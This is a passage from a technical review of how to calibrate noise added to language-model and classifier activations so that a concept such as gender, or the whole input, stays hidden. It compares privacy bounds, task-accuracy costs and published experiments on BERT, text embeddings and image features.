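Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, use Pufferfish to protect properties of a whole dataset, such as the share of women among an insurer's customers, or of the distribution it came from. They explicitly distinguish this from hiding one person's attribute, so their guarantee limits information about the share of women, not about any one customer's gender. However, the calculation also works for a single person if the secret is that person's label and the output is one coordinate of the activation.

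Their *attribute-private Gaussian mechanism* takes account of the variation that the output already has. Let Δ now be the largest difference between the output's mean under one secret and its mean under another, and let V be the smallest variance that the output has once the secret is known. The mechanism adds noise with variance

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/τ)·Δ²/κ² − V,

or none if this is negative. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.00001, the total standard deviation has to be 4.8Δ. If the output naturally varies with a standard deviation of 3Δ, the added noise needs only 3.8Δ, and if it varies by 4.8Δ or more, the company can release it unchanged.

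The proof assumes that the output is exactly Gaussian given the secret, with the same variance for every secret. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for other distributions. If the real distributions differ from Gaussian ones by at most a factor of e^λ, apart from events of probability η, then κ rises to κ + 2λ and τ to e^λ·τ + η. This version gives no protection for discrete distributions, although they describe it as applying to them. A Gaussian assigns zero probability to any finite set of points, so by their own definition η would have to be 1. This matters because natural variation with only two values can leave gender fully exposed even when its variance is large.

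### Noise shaped by the covariance

PAC privacy requires neither labels nor a list of secrets. It uses only the covariance Σ_H of the clean activations:

I(X;T) ≤ ½ ln det(Id + Σ_H Σ⁻¹).

The company can look for the covariance Σ that meets the limit with the least total noise variance. Let λᵢ be the variance of the embedding along the i-th eigenvector of Σ_H, and let eᵢ be the noise variance along the same direction. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the bound is at most ½ Σᵢ λᵢ/eᵢ, so keeping ½ Σᵢ λᵢ/eᵢ at ε is enough to meet the limit.

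At the minimum, a little extra noise has to reduce the sum by the same amount in every direction. The derivative of λᵢ/eᵢ is −λᵢ/eᵢ², so eᵢ must be proportional to √λᵢ. Choosing the constant to meet the limit gives

eᵢ = √λᵢ · (Σⱼ √λⱼ)/(2ε),

with a total noise variance of (Σⱼ √λⱼ)²/(2ε).

Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1, and the limit is 0.01 nats. The standard deviations are 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so the noise variances are 3 × 4/0.02 = 600 and 1 × 4/0.02 = 200. Their total is 800, while isotropic noise would need 500 in each direction, or 1,000 in total. The exact log-determinant gives 0.0099 nats, so replacing the logarithm changes the result very little. The direction with more variance gets more noise in absolute terms but less in proportion to the embedding's spread. The noise's standard deviation is about 8 times the embedding's in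 that direction and about 14 times in the other.

Shaping the noise helps more when a few directions account for most of the embedding's variance. In 768 dimensions, if the embedding's standard deviation in the j-th direction is proportional to 1/j, the shaped noise vector is about one-fifth as long as an isotropic one with the same guarantee. If the embedding varies equally in all directions, shaping does not make the noise vector any shorter.

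Protecting the whole input is stricter than protecting C. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the second coordinate is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the first has nothing to do with gender. To hide only gender, the company can leave the first coordinate alone and add noise with a variance of 49.5 to the second. That is about one-sixteenth of the 800 needed to hide both coordinates. With the larger amount, only 0.0025 of the permitted 0.01 nats can concern gender, and most of the noise protects information that the company may want to share.

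*PAC Privacy* gives a similar example for a single record in a dataset. The program publishes the average of n records, each an independent Gaussian vector in d dimensions. If the leakage limit is at least d/(n−1) nats per record, the average needs no noise because the other records already hide each one, though the whole-dataset bound would still require some.

The whole-input guarantee covers every inference an observer might attempt. *PAC Privacy* proves that the KL divergence between the observer's success rates with and without T, treated as two coin flips, is at most I(X;T). If X is one of 100 equally likely biographies, a guess without T is right 1% of the time. A leakage of 0.01 nats can raise this to at most 2.7%, and 1 nat to at most 36%.

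*PAC Privacy* calculates the noise needed for the average of about 30,000 images drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The shaped noise needs an expected length of 0.28, while the worst-case calculation requires 17.7, which is 63 times as much. Isotropic noise needs 3.94, so much of the saving comes from the shape. The comparison uses a limit of 1 nat for the whole input. This exceeds the 0.693 nats of a balanced label, so it would guarantee nothing about gender. A limit of 0.01 nats would take about ten times the noise. Averages over thousands of images also vary far less than single activations, so the factor of 63 doesn't carry over to embeddings.

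The following table compares the three calculations for the same embeddings, which have 768 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Gender's only effect is to shift the embeddings by one unit, and almost all of them are shorter than 30 units. The gender label is balanced, and the leakage limit is 0.01 nats.

| Method | What the company must know | What the limit covers | σ in each coordinate |
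|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at r = 30 | Nothing about the data | Every concept, for any data | 212 |
| Covariance | Variance in each direction | Every concept, for data with this covariance | 196 |
| Distance between classes | That W₂ = 1 | Gender only, for these two distributions | 3.5 |

A typical embedding in this example is 28 units long. Knowing the covariance hardly helps because the variance is spread evenly. Nearly all the reduction in noise comes from protecting one concept instead of everything. That reduction depends on the value of W₂, which the company would need some way to establish.

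### Attaching a confidence level

The company has to estimate the covariance from a sample, and an underestimate would produce too little noise. *PAC Privacy* deals with this by adding a safety margin. Its main algorithm splits the limit ε into two parts, v and β, and works as follows:

1. Draw m random inputs, run the program on each and record the outputs, which must have length at most r.
2. Calculate the sample covariance and its eigenvectors.
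3. Check whether every eigenvalue above a threshold c is well separated from all the others.
4. If so, add 10cv/β to each eigenvalue and apply the formula for eᵢ, with v in place of ε. If not, use isotropic noise with variance (total sample variance + dc)/(2v).

The calibration includes the separation test because a sample does not reliably determine the eigenvectors of nearly equal eigenvalues. With probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of sample, the leakage is then at most v + β. This confidence level applies to the calibration as a whole, so in the remaining cases the noise may be too weak for everyone whose embedding the company releases.

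The guarantee requires c to be at least a constant times

r·[√((d + ln(4/γ))/m) + √(d·ln(4/γ)/m)],

once m exceeds d + ln(4/γ). The theorem states only that this constant exists. If it were 1, a company with 768-dimensional embeddings, rescaled so that r = 1, would get c ≈ 0.096 from a million biographies at 99% confidence. But the average variance per direction cannot be more than 1/768 ≈ 0.0013. The safety margin would swamp the estimates, and the algorithm would ask for more noise than clipping alone. It would take more than 5 billion biographies to bring the total margin, dc, below r². An embedding whose variances fall off smoothly would probably also fail the separation test, although *PAC Privacy* describes such failures as very rare in practice.

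A second, less demanding algorithm in *PAC Privacy* measures only the average squared distance between the outputs for two random inputs, and adds isotropic noise with variance (average + c)/(2ε). It needs m ≥ 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c² pairs of inputs, whatever the dimension, or about 92,000 for r = 1, c = 0.02 and 99% confidence. It adds less noise than clipping only if the average squared distance plus c is less than r², so it suits embeddings that mostly lie close together, with a few far away.

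A later method by Sridhar and colleagues avoids estimating eigenvectors. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) calls it Efficient-PAC. The company fixes a set of perpendicular directions in advance, measures the variance along each, and uses these variances in place of λᵢ. The bound holds for any such directions, and a poor choice only increases the noise required. The algorithm keeps sampling until the estimated variances stop changing much, which is weaker evidence of their accuracy than a confidence bound.

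The company can also bound the distance between the classes with a known confidence level, because the average squared distance under any pairing of women's and men's embeddings is an upper bound on W₂². The simplest method is to pair them at random. In the example from the table, the average squared distance is 1,537 for random pairs and 1 for the best pairing. Clipping at r = 30 keeps each squared distance below 3,600, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the average over 10,000 independent pairs understates the true average by at most 55, with 99% confidence. Noise of σ ≈ 140 then gives a valid guarantee for gender. This method needs few samples, but it requires 40 times the noise that the true W₂ would. Pairing people within the same profession would lower the distance, provided that the pairs still reproduce the whole distribution of each group.

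### How loose the Gaussian bound is

Zhang and Vorobeychik analyse how much unnecessary noise PAC privacy adds. They prove that the log-determinant bound exceeds the true I(X;T) by exactly the KL divergence between the distribution of T and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The two are equal only if T is Gaussian, so two programs with the same nominal limit may leak different amounts.

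At a limit of 0.01 nats, the gap is negligible for a balanced two-valued signal but can be large when the data contain rare extreme values. Suppose all embeddings are identical except for one in a thousand, which lies 100 units away from the rest. Even without noise, the output reveals only 0.0079 nats about the input, which is within the limit, but calibrating with the Gaussian bound would still add noise with σ ≈ 22.

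Zhang and Vorobeychik propose two corrections that reduce the bound by a cautious estimate of the gap. One trains a function to tell samples of T from samples of the matching Gaussian, tests it on fresh samples and allows for sampling error. The other uses the average Wasserstein distance between the two distributions along random directions. Both lower the leakage the company must report for noise it has already chosen, which leaves more of the limit for later releases.

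They also define *Residual-PAC privacy*, which measures the observer's remaining uncertainty about the input, H(X|T), instead of how much the observer has learned. Their algorithm trains a decoder to reconstruct X from T and adjusts the noise until the decoder's average loss reaches a target. When they added noise to the final outputs of classifiers for three image datasets and one news dataset, this algorithm used less noise than the two Gaussian methods at every limit they tried.

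The smaller noise comes with a weaker guarantee, though. A decoder's average loss is never below H(X|T), and equals it only if the decoder is the best possible one. A weak decoder therefore makes the estimate of the observer's uncertainty too high, so the algorithm adds too little noise. A failed probe has the same problem. The reported match between target and estimated uncertainty does not rule out this error if the estimate depends on the same decoder.

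### What the company has to trust

Clipping depends only on correct code and properly random noise. The covariance method also depends on the sample, and *PAC Privacy* states that the method does not apply when the company cannot draw data from the distribution it wants to protect. Measuring the distance between classes also requires correct labels. If 10% of the gender labels in a balanced sample are wrong at random, the measured class separation is 80% of the true one. Noise that the company set for 0.01 nats of leakage then allows 0.0155 nats in the pure-shift case.

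If the company also uses data to choose the clipping radius, the centre or an erasure method, it should measure the distance on biographies it didn't use for those choices. Otherwise it may choose settings that happen to make the groups look closest in one sample.

The biographies may also change after calibration. In the pure-shift case, if a new group of users writes in a way that makes the class separation 50% larger, the leakage rises from 0.01 to 0.022 nats. Clipping still limits the leakage, but the limit is below the label's entropy only if σ is more than about 0.58r. With σ = 3.5 and r = 30, the noise is far too weak for that, so the company could not fall back on the clipping limit.

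Song and colleagues prove a limit on how much a Pufferfish guarantee can weaken when the true distribution lies outside the assumed family. If, within each gender, the probability of every possible biography stays within a factor of e^D of its probability under some distribution in the family, κ rises by at most 2D. For example, if these probabilities change by a factor of at most 1.1, κ can rise from 0.284 to 0.475, and the leakage limit for a balanced label from 0.01 to 0.027 nats. A company that expects such changes can include the changed distributions in the family from the start, which requires more noise. If a kind of biography appears that had zero probability under every distribution in the family, D is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

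## Why does the noise hurt the task, and how much must it?

The recipients of T want to predict professions from it, but the noise that hides gender also makes professions harder to tell apart. Some of this damage depends on the covariance of the noise, which the company can choose. The rest comes from the correlation between gender and profession, and no noise that hides gender can avoid it.

### What reaches a linear readout

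Suppose a recipient separates nurses from surgeons with a *linear readout*, which works like a linear probe and computes the score wᵀT. The noise adds wᵀN to the score, which increases its variance by wᵀΣw. If the company adds noise only along a unit vector v, this increase is σ²(wᵀv)². With isotropic noise, it is σ²‖w‖².

This example measures everything in units of the class separation for gender, so ‖δ‖ = 1, and v points along δ. The vector w also has length 1, and its cosine with v is 0.2. The two professions are equally common, and their mean embeddings are 2 units apart along w. Within each profession, embeddings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Setting σ = 3.5, roughly the noise required for a limit of 0.01 nats in the pure-shift case, gives the following results.

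| Noise | Variance added to the score | Accuracy, original readout | Accuracy, retrained readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Along v only | 0.49 | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Isotropic | 12.25 | 61.1% | 61.1% |

Retraining helps with directional noise because the readout can rely on the part of w perpendicular to v, which receives no noise and keeps 98% of the separation between the professions. Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction, so the readout can't avoid it this way. Directional noise does more harm when the task and the concept overlap more. If the cosine between w and v were 0.9, it would cut the original readout's accuracy to 62%, and retraining would only bring it back to 82%.

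Directional noise gives the weaker guarantee, though, because an observer can also look for gender information in the other 767 directions. A compromise is to add weaker noise there too. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in those directions, the retrained readout is still 91.7% accurate. Total leakage then stays at or below 0.02 nats as long as any further difference between women and men in those directions is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.14.

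### What reaches the output of a network

If several more layers process T, there is no single w. The cost then depends on how sensitive the network's output is to each direction of the activation. Let P_h be the probabilities that the later layers assign to the possible outputs when the activation is h. The *Fisher information* of the output with respect to the activation is the matrix

F = E[g gᵀ], where g is the gradient of ln P_h(y) with respect to h,

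and the average runs over outputs y drawn from P_h. The cost of the noise follows in three steps:

1. The KL divergence from P_h to P_{h+n} is zero at n = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero.
2. Its matrix of second derivatives at n = 0 is F, so for a small perturbation n, the divergence is approximately ½nᵀFn.
3. For noise with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of nᵀFn is tr(FΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

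The noise therefore changes the output by about ½ tr(FΣ) nats, with F averaged over inputs. Bell uses this quantity as the utility loss from releasing a noisy hidden state. For a logistic readout that predicts "nurse" with probability q, F is q(1−q)wwᵀ. The loss is then ½q(1−q)·wᵀΣw, which weights the variance from before by how undecided the prediction is.

Noise along v harms the task by ½σ²vᵀFv, and isotropic noise harms it by ½σ² tr(F). Isotropic noise does 768 times as much harm if the output is equally sensitive to all 768 directions, and the same amount if the output is sensitive only to v.

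In the pure-shift case, this also gives a minimum cost for any covariance. The matrix Σ − δδᵀ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) never has a negative eigenvalue, so tr(FΣ) is at least δᵀFδ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Using the SNR that a leakage limit of ε allows,

½ tr(FΣ) ≥ p(1−p)·δᵀFδ / (2(e^(2ε) − 1)).

Adding noise only along δ achieves this minimum harm to the task. For a balanced label and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 12.4 times ½δᵀFδ, the harm done by moving an embedding from the men's mean to the women's. Hiding gender can therefore do no harm if that move leaves the output unchanged, but it does substantial harm if the task depends on the difference between the means.

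Hiding every direction hurts the task much more. Bell proves that if the noise hurts the task by at most K nats, there is a difference Δ between two activations with ΔᵀFΔ = ρ² and ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≥ ρ²d/(2K), where d is the number of dimensions. This is because the K nats must cover all d directions, so at least one direction gets no more than an average share. With d = 768 and K = 1, an observer can still tell some pairs of activations apart 99.9% of the time, even though their predictions differ by only 0.05 nats. The theorem doesn't show that a real concept lies along Δ.

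### When the quadratic cost misleads

The approximation holds for small perturbations, but the noise used to bound leakage is usually large. Suppose a logistic readout assigns equal probability to nurse and surgeon (q = 0.5), and noise with a standard deviation of 10 reaches its score. The approximation gives 12.5 nats, nearly 4 times the true average divergence of 3.4 nats. When the readout assigns one of them a probability of 0.999, the same noise produces a true average divergence of 1.5 nats, about 30 times the approximate value of 0.05.

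Language models seem prone to the second kind of error. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), an early study, divides this stream into regions where small changes barely affect the model's output. The boundaries between regions become sharper with training and model size. For GPT-2, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the output distribution changed abruptly only after more than 40% of the activation had been replaced with another. In the middle of such a region F is nearly zero, so the formula predicts almost no harm to the task, even from noise that pushes the activation across a boundary.

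*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures the distance to the boundary directly by rotating an early activation in a chosen direction and recording the smallest angle at which the response near the end of the network exceeds a threshold. A designer could use a similar test to check whether the planned noise stays within the range where the quadratic formula applies. Divergence measures how far the output moves from the noiseless network's output, which may itself be wrong, so even an accurate divergence does not measure the loss of accuracy.

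### Why the noise is Gaussian

Both formulas for the harm to the task depend on the noise only through its covariance. Among noise distributions with the same covariance, the company can therefore choose whichever hides the most without increasing that harm. Eftekhari and Papyan use a theorem that Gaussian noise is the worst case for communication, which supports choosing a Gaussian.

When noise with variance σ² is added to a single Gaussian signal with variance s², an observer can estimate the signal by multiplying the noisy value by s²/(s² + σ²). The error of this estimate has variance s²σ²/(s² + σ²), whatever the shape of the noise. The observer's remaining uncertainty is at most the entropy of a Gaussian with that variance, so the observer learns at least ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²). Gaussian noise allows exactly this amount, so no noise with the same variance allows less. The same theorem applies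 to a Gaussian task signal, so Gaussian noise is also the most destructive to the task in the directions where it is added.

A concept label is not Gaussian, so Gaussian noise may not be the best at hiding it. *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (2012) cites an analysis of a channel with binary input, for which the worst noise is discrete. For a balanced label, however, combining the linear estimate with Pinsker's inequality shows that at least SNR/(2(1 + SNR)) nats leak whatever the shape of the noise. At the noise level for 0.01 nats, this lower bound is 0.0099 nats, so changing the shape could reduce the leakage by at most about 1%.

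Discrete noise is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated class separation. If the estimate is 1% too low and the noise steps are set to match it, the noise can completely fail to hide gender, as the two-valued natural variation did in the earlier example.

### When the task label reveals the concept

So far, the task and the concept have interfered only because their directions overlap. If the labels themselves are correlated, accurate predictions of one reveal the other. Let Y be the task label, and let H(Y|C) be the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once C is known. Then

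I(C;T) ≥ I(Y;T) − H(Y|C).

The proof uses the chain rule. T's information about Y is at most its information about Y and C together, which equals I(C;T) + I(Y;T|C). The last term cannot exceed H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) proves the same inequality for any disclosure of useful data that are correlated with private data. The inequality holds however T is computed, so it applies to every noise design and erasure method.

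Suppose half the people are nurses and half are surgeons, and that 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. If Y is profession and C is gender, H(Y|C) is 0.325 nats. A release that keeps 0.5 nats of information about profession must then leak at least 0.175 nats about gender. One that keeps all 0.693 nats must leak at least 0.368 nats, which is how much profession itself reveals about gender.

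Read the other way, a leakage limit of 0.01 nats allows at most 0.335 nats about profession. By Fano's inequality, this caps task accuracy at 88.4%. The parity gap from the first section gives a much lower cap. Any rule that labels people "nurse" from T selects women and men at rates that differ by at most √(2ε), but the true rates are 90% and 10%. In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between the rule's rate and the true one. Averaging over the groups gives

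accuracy ≤ 1 − ½(0.8 − √(2ε)).

| Leakage limit | Most information about profession | Accuracy cap from that information | Accuracy cap from the parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.325 nats | 87.9% | 60.0% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.335 nats | 88.4% | 67.1% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.425 nats | 92.4% | 82.4% |

A release that depends on both labels can attain the 60% in the first row. It reveals "nurse" for 10% of women and 10% of men, "surgeon" for another 10% of each, and nothing for everyone else, so a recipient who sees a profession learns nothing about gender. The recipient knows the profession of 20% of people and guesses the rest, which gives 60%. The 2022 paper by Zamani and colleagues shows that no zero-leakage release can do better in this example. Such a release can convey at most 0.2 bits (0.139 nats) about profession, less than half of the 0.325 nats that the general inequality allows.

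If the activation contains only the profession, even that much is impossible. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which zero leakage forces zero information about the task, and this example meets it. At a leakage limit of 0.01 nats, task accuracy could then be at most 58.8%, because any difference in T between professions produces a difference 80% as large between women and men.

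If 90% of women and 10% of men are nurses, the mean embeddings of women and men differ by 80% of the separation between the professions, even if gender has no other effect. With professions 2 units apart, as before, the W₂ distance between women and men is at most 1.79. The Wasserstein bound then requires σ ≈ 6.3 along the task direction, so a readout along that direction is only 56% accurate. Using a different readout direction no longer helps, because no other direction distinguishes the professions.

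Erasing gender first leads to the same conflict. He and colleagues show which comparisons get worse when a linear task score has the same mean for women and men. Suppose that before erasure, the score ranks a random nurse above a random surgeon 92% of the time, regardless of gender. In their idealised model with normally distributed scores, erasure lowers this to 61% for a female nurse and a male surgeon, a combination that makes up 81% of nurse–surgeon pairs. The rate rises to 99.5% for a male nurse and a female surgeon, but they make up only 1% of pairs.

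He et al. propose limiting only what the embedding reveals about the concept beyond the task label, so the company would limit I(C;T|Y) instead of I(C;T). A release that contained only the profession would have I(C;T|Y) = 0 and perfect task accuracy, so the two goals no longer conflict. But an observer could still guess gender correctly 90% of the time from the profession, so this target makes sense only if the company accepts that inference.

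Protecting the whole input restricts the task even more. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) note in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* that, for prompts sent to a remote language model, the information about the task cannot exceed the information about the prompt. The same limit applies to the clipping and covariance methods in the previous section. If those methods hold I(X;T) to 0.01 nats, no balanced yes-or-no task can exceed 57.1% accuracy, even one unrelated to gender.

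### Training with noise, and how the network can escape it

Training with the noise on can recover some of the avoidable loss. With a linear readout and squared error, the average loss over the noise equals the loss without noise plus wᵀΣw, the variance that the noise adds to the score. Training therefore pushes w towards directions with less noise. In a deeper network, the later layers can become less sensitive to the noisy directions, and the earlier layers can move the task classes further apart.

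The earlier layers can also defeat the protection. Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, describe how this works in a network with ReLU neurons. Let one layer compute a = Wx + b, add noise N and apply ReLU, and let the next layer multiply the result by weights U. If training multiplies W and b by 10 and divides U by 10, the next layer receives

(U/10)·ReLU(10a + N) = U·ReLU(a + N/10).

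The network still computes the same function without noise, but with noise it behaves as if σ were a tenth as large. Training tends to produce this change because it lowers the task loss.

The change also multiplies the SNR for gender by 100. If the company had set σ for a leakage of 0.01 nats in the pure-shift case, the cap would rise to 0.55 nats, and the best probe's accuracy would rise from 55.7% to 92.2%. The formula ½ ln(1 + SNR) still holds, but it is an error to keep using the value of δ from before training.

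One remedy is to freeze the layers that produce H. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which uses noise to make networks robust to modified inputs, adds Gaussian noise at one layer of a fully trained network, freezes all weights up to and including that layer, and trains the later layers for 10 epochs. The later layers can adapt to the noise, but the activations cannot grow, so a bound calibrated beforehand remains valid for the same data.

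If the earlier layers are trained too, the network needs a limit on the size of its activations, which engineers call a power constraint. Shekhovtsov and Flach recommend adding the noise after a normalization step, which keeps the average SNR fixed. Many normalization layers end with a learned rescaling. Eftekhari and Papyan add their training noise before that step, so the rescaling affects signal and noise equally. If the noise were added afterwards, the network could learn to enlarge the signal relative to the noise.

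Normalization fixes the total power but not how much of it encodes gender. Suppose each of 768 coordinates has a variance of 1 after normalization, and the class separation is 1 before training. A network could still devote every coordinate to gender, which would raise the separation to about 55. That extreme is unlikely, but training on a task that correlates with gender tends to push the groups further apart. The company must therefore measure the distance between the groups again after training and reset the noise. Otherwise, its only guarantee comes from the maximum length of the activations, and that clipping bound requires much more noise.

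## What has activation noise cost in experiments?

The losses in task performance in the previous section come from formulas and small examples. Several groups have measured these losses by adding noise to the activations of real networks, mostly language models. The language-model studies below kept the noise on during task testing, unlike the MNIST experiment described earlier. But all of these groups set their noise to protect the whole input, and none plots a certified limit on I(C;T) for a concept label against task accuracy. Only one also tested an attack on a single label.

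### Noise in BERT

*DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) added Gaussian noise to BERT's activations during both fine-tuning and use. Two of its three tasks, SST-2 and IMDb, were to judge whether a film review is positive, and the third, QQP, was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper rescaled each activation to length 1, so that any two are at most 2 apart, and set the amount of noise with a more exact version of the Gaussian mechanism, using τ = 0.00001. The guarantee covers the whole text, because it limits how well an observer can tell any two texts apart.

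The accuracies in this table are for noise added to BERT's final output. The last two columns come from applying the earlier clipping argument to the smallest Gaussian noise that meets each κ, and are not from the paper.

| κ | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP | Leakage cap for a balanced label | Highest possible accuracy for a balanced label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2% | 53.5% | 63.1% | 0.0025 nats | 52.8% |
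| 1 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 63.5% | 0.0089 nats | 55.3% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 62.2% | 67.5% | 0.030 nats | 59.9% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 70.9% | 76.9% | 0.097 nats | 67.8% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 86.5% | 0.26 nats | 79.8% |
| No noise | 91.8% | 83.8% | 90.2% | none | 100% |

The maximum accuracy in the last column applies to the task as well as the observer, since whether a review is positive is also a yes-or-no property of the text. Half of the IMDb reviews are positive, yet the reported IMDb accuracy is above the maximum in every row with noise. The noise must therefore have been weaker than the stated κ requires. At κ = 8, activations that can be 2 apart need a noise variance of 1.44, but Du and colleagues report about 0.6. All the SST-2 and IMDb accuracies would be possible if they had set the noise for a distance of 1 instead of 2. At the stated privacy levels, the true accuracies would be lower than the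 table shows. A leakage limit of 0.01 nats for every balanced label corresponds to κ ≈ 1, at which even the best classifier would be only slightly more accurate than chance.

Du and colleagues also report accuracies close to the baseline, but under a weaker guarantee. They assume that a shuffler mixes all users' noisy activations, so that an observer cannot link an activation to a person. This assumption lets them state a much smaller κ for the same noise. The next table gives accuracies for shuffled κ of about 1, 3 and 8, in that order.

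| Where the noise enters | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 60.6%, 61.5%, 62.8% | 50.0%, 50.0%, 50.0% | 65.3%, 65.9%, 65.9% |
| After layer 7 of 12 | 86.2%, 88.2%, 88.7% | 77.7%, 78.8%, 79.2% | 88.4%, 88.9%, 89.3% |
| Final output | 88.7%, 90.1%, 90.6% | 81.0%, 81.6%, 82.7% | 89.9%, 89.9%, 90.4% |

Noise does less harm in later layers, partly because fewer layers have to process the noisy values.

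Du and colleagues tested two attacks on the activations, only at a shuffled κ of about 8. The first guessed each word of the text by finding the vocabulary entry nearest to its input embedding. It recovered every word without noise, but with noise it recovered 18.1% of them on SST-2, 14.2% on IMDb and 24.6% on QQP. The second, more elaborate attack did slightly worse. However, noise at the input reduced IMDb accuracy to chance. They reported no inversion results for noise at the final output, where task accuracy was good.

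The second attack targeted a concept label, the genre of the film under review. A small neural network predicted one of four genres from the final output. Adding noise reduced its success rate from 68.7% to 27.6%, because it then predicted "action" for nearly every review. This happened wherever the noise was added, including at the final output, where SST-2 accuracy was still 90.6%.

This is the most encouraging result for a company that wants to hide one label, but it shows only that one probe failed and doesn't bound the leakage. The attacker trained on IMDb reviews and then classified SST-2 sentences, so an attacker trained on more similar text might have done better. The guarantee for the whole text doesn't provide a useful bound on genre either. By Fano's inequality, 90.6% accuracy requires at least 0.38 nats of information about sentiment, so a cap that covers every balanced label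 could not be lower than that. A useful cap for genre would have to come from the distance between genres, which Du and colleagues did not measure.

### Noise on stored embeddings and image features

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied the vectors that search engines store for each document. Their attack, Vec2Text, guesses a text, computes its embedding, and uses the difference from the stolen embedding to correct the guess. With up to 50 rounds of correction and a wide search, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from embeddings by GTR-base, a model for text search. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

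As a simple defence, they added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ to every coordinate of the embedding. The next table shows the search quality, averaged over standard retrieval tasks, and the similarity between the original texts and the attack's reconstructions after ten rounds of correction, measured on the 0-to-100 BLEU scale.

| λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
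|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2%, while BLEU fell by 87%. The paper's text also says search quality survives at λ = 0.1, but its table shows this for λ = 0.001. The protected quantity is again the whole text, but Morris and colleagues warn that an observer might still infer coarser information, such as the medical field of a clinical note.

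Vec2Text was also trained only on clean embeddings, and an attacker who trained on noisy ones might recover more. The noise gives no useful guarantee against such an attacker. If the embeddings have length 1, the clipping bound for a balanced label is 4.6 nats at λ = 0.01 and 2.3 nats at λ = 0.1, where search no longer works. Both are far above the label's entropy of 0.693 nats.

Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024), a team at Meta, looked for a guarantee against reconstruction in *Guarantees of Confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins Bounds*. They added noise to the features of image classifiers, which are the activations just before the final classification. Suppose that changing one pixel by Δx moves the clean features by Δh. The bound states that any unbiased estimate of that pixel from the noisy features has a variance of at least

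Δx²/(exp(‖Δh‖²/σ²) − 1).

If changing a pixel's brightness by 0.5 moves the features by one noise standard deviation, an unbiased estimate of the brightness has a standard error of at least 0.38. If the same change moves them by three, the minimum drops to 0.006, which gives almost no protection. With noise that barely reduced accuracy, the bounds were nearly useful for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They were too weak on their own for two standard networks trained on ImageNet. The bounds don't apply to biased estimates, which can use knowledge of what images usually look like, and they don't limit I(C;T).

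### A weak observer and a strong one

Bell ran a much broader test on language models. The model reads a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens, and the company releases the last token's activation at one layer, plus Gaussian noise. The observer has a list of candidate prompts, knows the clean activation for each, and must identify which one produced T. The noise is therefore meant to protect the identity of the whole prompt.

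In an early experiment on Mistral-7B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations, Bell confined the noise at layer 16 to 128 directions along which prompts differ a lot but which barely affect the model's output. The observer chose the candidate nearest to T by ordinary distance. This picked the right prompt out of 500 candidates 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other kinds of noise that harmed the output equally, which made the new noise look 13 times better.

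It failed completely against an observer who knew the covariance. This observer ranked each candidate h by

(T − h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (T − h),

which gives less weight to directions with more noise. (Bell adds a small constant to Σ so that it has an inverse.) The other 3,968 directions had no noise, so this observer could effectively ignore the 128 noisy ones and compare the rest exactly. It identified the right prompt every time, at every noise level Bell tried. The failure is the same as in the earlier example with two copies of the gender label, where the noise covered only one copy.

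Designing against the weak observer makes this failure likely. The total noise along the directions in which prompts differ misleads that observer, so the best design for a given loss in task performance puts all the noise into a single direction. Against the strong observer, this design is almost the same as adding no noise.

The harm to the output was also large, at about 7 nats of KL divergence. Bell describes a change of 5.3 nats in the same model as enough to make its next-token prediction essentially random, so the apparent advantage came at a noise level where the model was no longer useful.

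### The empty middle

Bell then tested 1,536 settings across 32 layers of five models, with 50,000 candidate prompts. A setting had moderate utility if noise left the model's most likely next token unchanged for at least half of the prompts. It had moderate privacy if the strongest observer tested ranked the right prompt first at most half the time. None of the settings met both conditions.

When Bell lowered the utility threshold from 50% to 20%, still no setting qualified. At 10%, three settings qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small. Bell also tried a variational bottleneck, a random layer that learns to compress the activation, and none of its 44 settings met both of the original conditions.

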